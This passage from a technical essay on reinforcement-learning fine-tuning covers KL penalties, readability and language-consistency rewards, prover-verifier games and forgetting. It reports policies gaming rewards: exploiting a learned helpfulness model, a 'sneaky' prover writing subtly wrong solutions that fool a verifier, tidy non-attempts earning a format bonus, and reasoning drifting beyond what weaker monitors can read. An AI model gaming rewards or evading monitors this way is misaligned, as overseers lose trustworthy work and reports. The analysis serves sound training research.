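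With a minimum coherence score, persuasiveness cannot make up for incoherence. However, coherence above 0.8 adds nothing to the reward, so training now favors the rougher argument. The threshold should therefore be the quality the practitioner wants, not the worst they could tolerate. If the judge's scores can be negative, the reward for failing text also has to be lower than the worst possible score, or the policy may learn to produce failing text to avoid a lower score.

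Moskovitz and colleagues constrain averages, and a minimum on the average is much weaker than a minimum for each message. A persuader could send the clear argument five times out of six and the rambling one once. Its average coherence would be exactly 0.80, and its average persuasion would be 0.658, higher than the rougher argument's 0.65.

Rewards commonly include simple minimum requirements for format. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to story continuations without a full stop in the right place, however positive their sentiment. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), an answer without the required box scores −2, a boxed wrong answer scores −1, and a boxed correct answer scores 1.

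Liu and colleagues recommend making an easy reward depend on a harder one that matters more. They tested this by giving their length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on the length reward also had a more predictable effect under this rule.

When training a model to persuade, the best reward to start with depends on how coherent the policy's messages already are. If nearly all of them are coherent, the reward can count persuasion only for messages that meet a minimum level of coherence, and most samples will still provide useful feedback. If most messages fall below that minimum, the policy will almost never receive the judge's persuasion score, so it is better to start with a graded coherence reward. In either case, the minimum does not filter out fluent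 fabrications.

### Why some reasoning recipes dropped the KL penalty

Much recent reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check. This removes one reason for a KL penalty, since there is no learned reward model to exploit. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from its starting point.

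A 32-billion-parameter model reached 50% accuracy on AIME with the recipe, compared with 30% with ordinary GRPO. The developers list how much accuracy rose as they added each of their other changes, but they give no separate result for removing the penalty. Their results show that this kind of training can work without the penalty, but they don't show whether removing it helps. The developers tested only mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about general language ability. They noticed gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, and dealt with them by giving every token equal weight in the loss.

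*UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO's objective as its default. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* turns off the penalty in both the reward and the loss.

*ARMOR* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the usual reverse KL penalty can fail in long training runs. In runs started from the point where overoptimization appears, penalty weights (β) up to 0.1 did not keep training both stable and improving. The policy concentrated on some ways of reasoning and abandoned others that still worked, a shift that reverse KL penalizes only weakly. At β = 1, the penalty discouraged every change, including useful ones.

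Other experiments support keeping the KL term. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on measures of their own confidence, which are easy to exploit, and found that a KL weight (β) of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse of their responses. *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score how relevant documents are to a search. The model lost much of its language ability and factual knowledge without a KL term, but stayed close to the original model with one. A persuader is more like these cases than DAPO, because its reward is narrow and its judge can be wrong.

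Current practice varies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, says that most papers include a KL term, but it also has a category for methods without this regularization. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that little experimental work had examined how to apply the KL term, and finds that its weight, its placement and the method of estimating the divergence can all affect stability and performance on unfamiliar tasks. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a newer approach, used for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which developers train a specialist model for each domain and then teach a single model from all of them. The final model doesn't have to inherit everything from any one specialist, even if each of them drifts.

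### Resetting the reference model

In a long training run, a fixed reference model can stall learning. As the policy improves, it moves further from the reference, until the penalty outweighs the task reward. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps the penalty but occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. It also resets the optimizer's state.

NVIDIA describes such a run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to write coherent reasoning. The developers argue that dropping the penalty makes more sense for a base model without that training. They used a β of 0.0001 and reset the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped improving. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. Over the run, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding.

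The recipe behind those gains also included varied tasks, changes to the update rule and several adjustments during training, so it is unclear how much the resets contributed. The penalty also did not prevent every language problem. In the third stage, responses suddenly became longer because the model kept repeating its answer instead of stopping. The developers fixed this by directly penalizing responses that did not end properly.

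Resetting also weakens the protection against a bad reward. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β). If that policy becomes the new reference model and training again reaches the optimum, the result is proportional to ρ(y) e^(2r(y)/β), the same as if β had been halved from the start. With β fixed at 0.1, the toy persuader sends gibberish 0.5% of the time before any reset, 5% after one reset, and 96% after four.

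This extra freedom may be what the developers want if the answer checker is reliable. But if a judge overrates some messages, each reset lets the policy exploit the same mistake further. Each reset also returns the logged divergence to zero, so anyone using this method should keep the original model and continue to measure the policy against it.

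## Rewarding readable language directly

A weak KL penalty with regular resets did not keep DeepSeek's R1-Zero readable. DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps on problems with checkable answers, using a KL coefficient (β) of 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for readability when training the next model, R1.

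### Counting words in the right language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is a simple fraction, computed over the model's reasoning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

The developers added the language reward directly to the other rewards. If a correct answer earns one point, a correct solution with 70% of its words in English gets 1.7, and one entirely in English gets 2. A wrong solution entirely in English gets 1, the same as a correct solution with no English.

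To measure the effect of the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics results were about the same, and coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the decline because people prefer readable reasoning. The full R1 is nearly a hundred times larger, so the reward may have affected it differently. DeepSeek also used other methods to make R1's reasoning readable. It trained the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning, and later removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code from the reasoning it trained the model to imitate.

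A policy can raise this fraction without writing more clearly. A solution with 60 English words out of 100 scores 0.6, and adding 100 words of English filler raises the score to 0.8. The string of stray adverbs that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment classifier would score 1.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) compares rewarding the fraction of words in the target language with giving a fixed bonus of 0.5 to any response that is long enough and mostly in that language. After ordinary training on Ukrainian mathematics problems, only 0.3% of the words were in the target language. Each of the two rewards, and a third method that detects responses in English, raised this share to between 82% and 88%, but none of them removed the conflict between using the target language and answering accurately.

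Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) give the broadest estimate of how much performance models lose by reasoning in the prompt's language instead of English. In *GRPO Beyond English*, they trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters in 11 languages, rewarding some runs for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the prompt's language. On languages the models had trained on, the runs rewarded for English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German, and one small Gemma model had double-digit gaps on easy mathematics. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, became much more consistent with very little loss of performance.

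The reward can also only reinforce behavior that the model already shows some of the time. Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only where at least 2.5% of a model's reasoning was already in that language.

### Rules for format and repetition

Dobler and colleagues gave language and format bonuses only for correct answers, and each bonus was half the size of the correctness reward. In preliminary runs with less widely used languages, some models had collapsed or overfitted to the format reward. If a format bonus doesn't require a correct answer, a model that rarely solves a problem can still get the bonus every time and may learn mostly from it.

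*LANG* (2026) uses a stricter reward, which gives a response 1 if its language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. *R3S* (2026) also requires no degenerate repetition, but gives 0.1 to a response that meets every requirement except the correct answer.

That 0.1 makes a large difference on hard problems. Suppose all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong, and four of them also break the language rule. With the all-or-nothing reward, every response gets 0 and the model learns nothing about language. With the 0.1 reward, the four that follow the rule get 0.1 and the other four get 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both 0.05, turns these rewards into signals of +1 and −1. The rule is also most needed on hard problems. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models keep to the requested language less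 reliably as tasks get harder. Letting them reason in whatever language they preferred didn't fix this. At the highest difficulty, a small model distilled from R1 still fell below 90% consistency in its answers for six of eight languages.

The small reward for tidy but wrong responses can teach the model to give up. A tidy response that makes no real attempt earns 0.1 every time. Suppose a serious attempt is right 5% of the time but breaks a rule half the time, which earns nothing. Its average reward is 0.5 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.0725, so training favors the tidy non-attempt.

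Repetition rules usually look for repeated strings, so they miss paraphrase. For example, "The offer stands. That offer still stands. Our offer has not changed." makes the same point three times without repeating any two-word sequence.

### Coherence judges

A simple rule can't check whether one sentence follows from another, but a language model can rate it. A language model used this way is a learned reward model and has the same weaknesses. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

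For general requests the developers had no checkable answers, so they trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. A language model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. Despite these precautions, the policy exploited the helpfulness model, and its reward kept rising while its results in competitive programming got worse. The developers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage.

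A coherence judge could fail in the same way if, for example, the policy learned to put "therefore" and "as we have seen" between unrelated claims. The precautions against order and length bias require little effort and are still worth taking, and it is also worth keeping the training run short.

Samuel and colleagues built a narrower judge that rates only fluency in Norwegian. They trained it to prefer corrected sentences from language learners' essays to the uncorrected versions, and original sentences to versions that had been machine-translated into English and back. Where human annotators had agreed on a preference, the judge's choice matched theirs 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than individual annotators' choices did (83.2%). They used the judge only to measure fluency, not as a reward. A policy rewarded by it could drift into text that resembles neither learners' mistakes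 nor bad translations, and the judge's accuracy on such text is unknown.

### Text that a weaker reader can check

Another approach is to reward text that lets a weaker reader tell whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct.

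Training goes in rounds. First, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Then the prover learns to write solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones when it is told to be helpful and incorrect ones when it is told to be sneaky. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, so it learns to spot the tricks that worked before.

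The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the average verifier score from each solution's score. Solutions at or below the average get −1. The others get their margin above the average if they fit the role, and minus that margin if they don't. For four made-up solutions in the helpful role:

| Solution | Verifier score relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 |
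| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.2 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.4 | −1 |

A correct solution with a low verifier score gets less reward than a wrong one with a middling score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, got slower and made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct, but its accuracy reached only about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this gap a legibility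 tax.

Whether the method works depends on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's original training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training with the method was unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The method also depends on knowing the right answers. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval, it learned to fool the verifier until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Repeating the cycle produced verifiers that were harder to fool, but people did not get better at judging the solutions. The sneaky prover moved from obvious mistakes to subtle ones, and contractors caught fewer of them. Both findings about people come from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

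A persuader rewarded only for persuading a judge is like the prover rewarded only for approval. Unlike the other readability rewards discussed so far, prover-verifier training would penalize the toy persuader for fabricating, but only if someone could label its messages true or false.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the tax by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness and freeze it. A second model, the translator, must then keep the solver's answer but rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while their version of the original game got 22.3%. They note that their prover in the original game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of the gap. They did not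 test readability on people.

The translator's reward also has a flaw when the solver is wrong. An explanation that convinces the verifier less than average gets a reward of −2. One that convinces it more than average gets a penalty equal to its margin above the average in standard deviations, which is always less than 2 with four explanations per problem. The translator therefore does better by sounding fairly convincing about a wrong answer. Also, a clear explanation written afterwards may not show how the solver reached its answer.

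### Staying fluent without a fluency reward

A model that starts out fluent may stay fluent as long as training doesn't teach it awkward language. Samuel and colleagues' method for languages with few training resources relies on this idea. It uses on-policy training, which reinforces only text the model itself has written, so the model never has to imitate awkward text.

They tested this on Norwegian, starting from an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They first fine-tuned it on 1,000 English conversations so that it would respond to requests. They then trained one copy by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian responses, and another to imitate machine translations of English responses to the same prompts. The judge, Mistral Nemo, rated qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness. It was not prompted to rate fluency, and its own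 Norwegian was poor.

The native speakers' 67.5% preference for the on-policy model was one result of a comparison of 300 pairs of responses. Each number is the percentage of fluency comparisons that the model in that row won, counting each tie as half a win.

| Model | Against on-policy model | Against translation-trained model | Against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy model | – | 67.5 | 91.8 |
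| Translation-trained model | 32.5 | – | 87.5 |
| The judge, Mistral Nemo | 8.2 | 12.5 | – |

The on-policy model wrote far better Norwegian than the judge that trained it. The difference between the two trained models was smaller, and annotators rated them equally fluent in about a third of comparisons.

To check that this wasn't specific to one judge, the researchers repeated the training with eight judges. On their automatic scale from 0 to 100, the judges' fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but every policy scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between the judges' fluency scores and the policies' was 0.067. During a longer run, fluency settled at about 93 within 50 steps.

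The earlier imitation training mattered more. Training on the 1,000 English conversations four times instead of once lowered the final score from 94.2 to 92.8. A single pass through a machine-translated version lowered it to 91.0.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the objective also contained a KL penalty and Samuel and colleagues don't report a run without it. The task also put little pressure on the policy to abandon ordinary Norwegian, since a helpful reply normally has to be readable. R1-Zero trained on its own text too, but its reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow its reasoning. A persuader falls between the two because the judge has to be able to interpret its messages, though the messages a program can interpret may differ from those a person can.

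### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller try to establish when reasoning becomes unreadable, and whether preventing it must make a model less capable. They consider a policy that writes some reasoning and then an answer, and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They define its language drift as an average over prompts:

drift = average of KL(human ‖ π)

Here "human" is the unknown distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. This is forward KL, so it is large when the policy almost never writes what people write.

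They prove three theorems, assuming that texts have a maximum length and that people have at least some tiny chance of writing any text.

Rewarding only correct answers does not limit how far a policy can drift. For each prompt, the policy could pair the best answer with the reasoning that people are least likely to write. It can put more and more probability on this combination without losing reward, and its drift grows without limit as it does.

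The second is that supervised training, in which a model imitates written examples, does limit how far the model can drift from human language. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, so a model that must always fit them at least as well as it did at the start can't drift infinitely far. The limit could still be enormous, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift more than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

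These two theorems explain why unreadable reasoning is possible, but not how likely it is. They describe training as any sequence of policies whose reward never falls, including sequences that no real training run would follow. They also leave out preservation terms.

The third theorem is that raising any finite limit on drift makes a higher reward possible. The policy with the highest possible reward gives the most likely correct answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, so a policy that never does has infinite drift. Mixing a little of it into the best policy within a finite limit increases the reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, since otherwise it would beat the best policy within that limit.

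### Does readability have to cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the third theorem that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without hurting performance. The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the drift can come entirely from the answers.

Suppose people reason correctly about a problem but write down the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a policy writes exactly the same reasoning but gets the answer wrong less often.

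| Policy's chance of a correct answer | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 nats |
| 99% | 0.14 nats |
| 99.9% | 0.37 nats |
| 99.99% | 0.60 nats |
| 100% | infinite |

A limit of 0.37 nats lowers this policy's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and the wording of its reasoning has not changed. The theorem holds here, since more drift always allows a little more reward, but the policy gives up only a trivial amount. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steep the trade-off is for real tasks.

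They anticipate the objection about answers and reply by considering problems that people can't solve. Human reasoning about such a problem mostly leads to wrong answers. A policy that kept this reasoning but added correct answers would be using the words to mean something else, which is real drift. But the policy could also write new reasoning that is correct and perfectly clear, such as a new proof in plain English. The definition counts this as drift too, as it would a private code, because people would have been unlikely to write it.

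Like forward KL, the definition penalizes nonsense only lightly. Forward KL charged the toy persuader just 0.69 nats for sending gibberish half the time. Limiting this quantity is therefore a poor substitute for requiring that people can follow the text.

Sullivan and Koller had not tested the third theorem experimentally by October 2026, though they plan to. They cite R1's language reward as consistent with it. That reward slightly lowered coding performance and did not clearly lower mathematics performance. They also note that mixing languages may not count as drift, because bilingual people do it too. Some readability rewards do lower performance, as the prover-verifier results show, and only experiments can measure by how much.

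### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Their own experiments test a different idea, that drift appears when a task requires the model to discover something new. A model that can already solve a problem mainly has to become more reliable at it, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model (a result called RL's Razor).

They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times with different random seeds. None of the models had been through instruction training, so the simple problems could stand in for much harder ones.

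Nobody can compute the distance from human language, so they measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each solution off at 10% intervals, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-trained models then guessed the solution's final answer without seeing the problem. A guess counted as right if it matched the policy's own answer, even if that answer was wrong. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which helped inspire the design, argues that this kind of legibility matters because safety monitoring increasingly depends on weaker models.

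Each legibility figure in the next table is the area between two curves, one for each training method, across all cut-off points. A negative number means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

| Model | Correct after RL | Correct after imitation | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy | Difference for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
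| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

Before training, Qwen's first answer was already right 41% of the time, but it then kept generating more questions, which spoiled its final answer. Roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems at first, and only their reasoning became harder to follow. This fits the hypothesis, but it is one comparison of three models on one dataset. Qwen also had different original training and is far more accurate than the other two.

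For the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained with the same method. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement learning understood each other's language less well than runs trained by imitation did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run's language drifted differently, so a monitor trained on the same data as the policy might not be able to read the policy's language.

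The printed examples are much milder than the gibberish described earlier. In a problem about the price of a $100 dog-grooming session after a 30% discount, Llama after reinforcement learning writes that the dog costs $100, then gives the correct price for the grooming. In another case it writes "2 - 25 = 23" instead of "25 - 2 = 23". Other examples are just wordy. To find the total number of sheep in three cities, the imitation-trained model adds all three numbers in one step, while the model trained with reinforcement learning adds two, states the third and then adds it. Both solutions are easy to follow, but a reader who sees the second one cut off before the last addition may guess the wrong total. The test therefore partly measures how early a solution states its answer.

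### Is the illegible part useful?

If unreadable passages help a model think, removing them will reduce its accuracy. Jose's 2025 paper on illegible reasoning seemed to show this. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, deleting the illegible passages made the models' answers considerably worse.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that when his R1 test was re-run on a new host, R1 was more readable and also slightly more accurate, with 40.5% of answers fully correct compared with 36.6% originally. In the original data, 42 of the 60 least legible responses had led to wrong answers. On the questions where the original reasoning had been worst, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% from the new host. This strengthens the suspicion that the original host caused much of the gibberish.

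Jose largely accepted this criticism. He replied that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, and that its automatic grader had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. But he pointed out that illegible text can be better than no text but worse than clear text. The deletion test compares it with no text, and the re-run compares it with clearer text from a better-configured model, so both results can be right. Deletion also makes the model continue from a broken passage, which could hurt its answer even if the missing words were useless.

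The comparison with clear text matters more for deciding whether to reward readability. Within a single set-up, Jose collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. They were on some questions, but on others they were less often correct, and there was very little correlation overall. If the same is true on a properly configured host, a developer could reinforce the clearer of a model's correct solutions and lose little accuracy, at least at first.

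## Protecting skills the task never tests

Rewards for readability score only the messages written by a model trained to persuade, so they do nothing to stop the model from getting worse at arithmetic. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that could do arithmetic, but training software usually computes the penalty on the task's own prompts, so it doesn't directly measure changes in how the policy answers arithmetic problems.

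### What a penalty on task prompts misses

Take a model with two adjustable numbers, w₁ and w₂. On persuasion prompts, the log-odds that it uses a certain phrase are w₁ + w₂. On arithmetic prompts, the log-odds of a correct answer are w₁ − w₂. At the start w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −1. The judge likes the phrase, so training raises its log-odds from 0 to 1, which it can do in several ways:

| Change | Uses the phrase | KL on persuasion prompts | Sums correct |
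|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 nats | 88% |
| Raise w₁ by 1 | 73% | 0.11 nats | 95% |
| Raise both by 0.5 | 73% | 0.11 nats | 88% |
| Raise w₂ by 1 | 73% | 0.11 nats | 73% |

The last three policies get the same reward and the same penalty, so the objective doesn't favor the other two over the one that damages arithmetic. A second penalty on arithmetic prompts would favor raising both numbers equally. A real model has billions of shared parameters and far more ways for such damage to go undetected. This is why Luo and colleagues trust KL divergence on the new task's prompts only when the old and new tasks are close.

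### Mixing in ordinary text and old tasks

OpenAI met this problem with InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Reinforcement learning made the model more helpful to customers but lowered its scores on reading comprehension, translation and other standard tests, a loss they called an alignment tax. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds the original pretraining task to the objective:

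average of [r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))] over the policy's responses + γ × average of log π(z) over pretraining text z

The first part is the penalized reward described earlier. The second part is higher when the policy gives more probability to ordinary text that people wrote. This differs from the language-modelling reward, in which a fixed model scores the policy's own writing. A policy that forgets French will give French text lower probability and score lower on the second part, even if no customer ever writes in French.

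With γ set to 27.8, PPO-ptx reduced the drops in score on all the affected tests. The model then beat the original GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but remained behind it on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. Raising β to 100 times its usual value did not recover the reading scores, and it lowered the reward considerably. This result fits the two-number example, because the KL penalty was computed on customers' requests.

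PPO-ptx is now mainly of historical interest, but developers still replay older tasks. They can have the policy answer old prompts again and score its answers, train it to imitate stored correct answers, or train it to match the reference model's probabilities. Matching probabilities requires no scorer, and it directly limits the divergence that bounds forgetting in Luo and colleagues' formula. CoKL, described earlier, uses stored correct answers from the reference model.

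*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much continued training on old tasks helps preserve those skills. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, and trained another copy on all three throughout. They scored each skill from 0, for the starting model, to 1, for a specialist trained on that skill alone. The sequential model averaged 0.78 and the joint model 0.88. Most of the difference was in mathematics, where the sequential model ended with 57% of the specialist's improvement and the joint model with about 89%. The sequential model's mathematics accuracy had fallen while it was learning software engineering.

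Replay needs old prompts, and Luo and colleagues point out that these are often unavailable because of privacy or cost. Replay also most reliably protects the skills those prompts cover. Someone training a model to persuade should therefore include a few hundred prompts for each skill that users depend on, and keep separate questions for testing.

### Limiting which weights change

Without old prompts, a developer can try to protect the parameters that old skills depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is the classic method. It rests on an approximation that holds when parameters have moved only a little:

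KL on old prompts ≈ ½ × Σ Fₖ × (change in parameter k)²

The Fisher information Fₖ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on old prompts respond to changes in parameter k. Moving the parameter by 0.1 changes those probabilities by a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats if Fₖ = 100, but only about 0.00005 nats if Fₖ = 0.01. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates Fₖ for each parameter at the end of one task, then penalizes the parameter's movement during the next task in proportion to Fₖ.

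Estimating Fₖ takes additional computation, so Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), uses how far each parameter moved during training as a substitute. After each task, CPO adds the parameters that moved most in each part of the network to a protected set. During later tasks, the loss includes the average absolute movement of the protected parameters. Luo and colleagues reason that policy-gradient updates tend to be larger for parameters to which the output is more sensitive. Their proof that movement ranks parameters by Fisher information needs several simplifying assumptions, so the experiments are more important evidence for the method.

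After training on five image-reasoning tasks in turn, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model averaged 67.3% across them with CPO, compared with 55.9% with GSPO, a relative of GRPO and the best of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. CPO's average was only 56.2% when it protected randomly chosen parameters, and 57.4% when it penalized squared movement instead of absolute movement. A squared penalty hardly resists small movements, so many protected parameters can each drift a little, whereas an absolute penalty pulls them back equally hard however far they have moved.

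CPO as published would not protect a finished model that a developer then trained only to persuade. The protected set is empty during the first task, so that stage is ordinary reinforcement learning. The developer would need an earlier checkpoint from the model's previous training to see which parameters had moved.

Older methods of this kind have a mixed record. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) added EWC to imitation training on ten successive sets of image classes. Accuracy on earlier classes still fell by 37.8 points from its best, compared with 39.8 without EWC.

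### Averaging the weights before and after

A developer can also wait until training is over and mix the old parameters back in:

new parameters = (1 − α) × parameters before training + α × parameters after training

The interpolated model is the original model at α = 0 and the trained one at α = 1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) found that this simple interpolation gave the best trade-off between reward and forgetting among the many methods it compared. The paper also proposed a version with a separate α for each group of layers, because different layers gave different trade-offs.

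The approximation behind EWC suggests why averaging can work. For small changes, divergence on old prompts grows with the square of the distance the parameters move, while the gain in reward grows roughly in proportion to that distance. Moving halfway would then keep about half the gain with about a quarter of the divergence. Larger changes may not follow this pattern. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, interpolated between a starting model and six specialists trained from it. Most of the improvement in business understanding appeared close to the starting model, but general reasoning improved little, or got worse, until the parameters were nearly those of the specialist.

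Averaging several specialists is even harder. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, a plain average of the three specialists scored only 0.33. Task arithmetic, which adds up the specialists' changes, scored 0.86 but kept just 73% of the improvement in mathematics. Averaging is still worth trying for a single persuader because it needs no more training. One can make ten mixtures in minutes and run the judge and the benchmarks on each.

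### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

In 2025 two groups reported that reinforcement learning damages a model's old skills much less than supervised training on written answers does. If they are right, practitioners may need less protection than the remedies above provide.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation by training dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each method, it measured the best performance the model could keep on six unrelated benchmarks at a given level of success on the new task. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores stayed nearly flat with reinforcement learning but fell with imitation, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. The reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty,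 so a penalty cannot explain the difference.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even one, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Forgetting, measured on the clothing, closely followed the KL divergence of the new network from the old one on the digits. A curve fitted to the results explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method had produced them, compared with 71% for the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small experiment.

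Suppose a network must label a picture of an even digit, and any even digit counts as correct. It initially assigns probability 0.4 to "2", 0.1 to "4", and the rest to odd digits. Reinforcement learning trains on the network's own outputs. Keeping the correct ones in their original proportions gives "2" 80% of the time and "4" 20%, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the initial distribution. Imitating a teacher who always writes "4" is just as accurate, but the divergence is 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting one.

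Imitation itself does not cause the forgetting. When the network was trained by imitation on the set of correct labels calculated to be closest to its original behavior, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then measured the average change in its scores on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. Reinforcement learning on Countdown raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on the puzzle by 60.4 points, and its average on the other tasks rose by 0.5. Imitating a 70-billion-parameter model's answers raised its Countdown score by only 25.5 points and lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4.

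They then removed parts of the method one at a time. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned instruction following. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, slowed learning, but forgetting stayed low in most cases. That left on-policy data as the likely reason for the low forgetting. Imitating correct answers from the starting model was not enough, because the policy soon moved away from that model. Having the current policy write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting, with less computation than generating them at every step.

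The groups disagree about how KL divergence relates to forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When the smallest Llama learned general knowledge, imitating the larger model produced more divergence but less forgetting than imitating its own earlier answers.

Their simulation also shows when reinforcement learning could lose its advantage over imitation. They represented old and new skills as separate bell curves, and reinforcement learning moved the new curve to its target while leaving the old one almost unchanged. When a single curve had to represent both skills, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation did. It also began to forget in the two-curve version when they moved the target farther away.

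### Longer sequences of tasks

Luo and colleagues challenged this view in *RL Forgets!*. Their five tasks were medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the five tasks, measured on each task just after training on it and again at the end of all training.

| Training method | Just after each task | At the end | Loss |
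|---|---|---|---|
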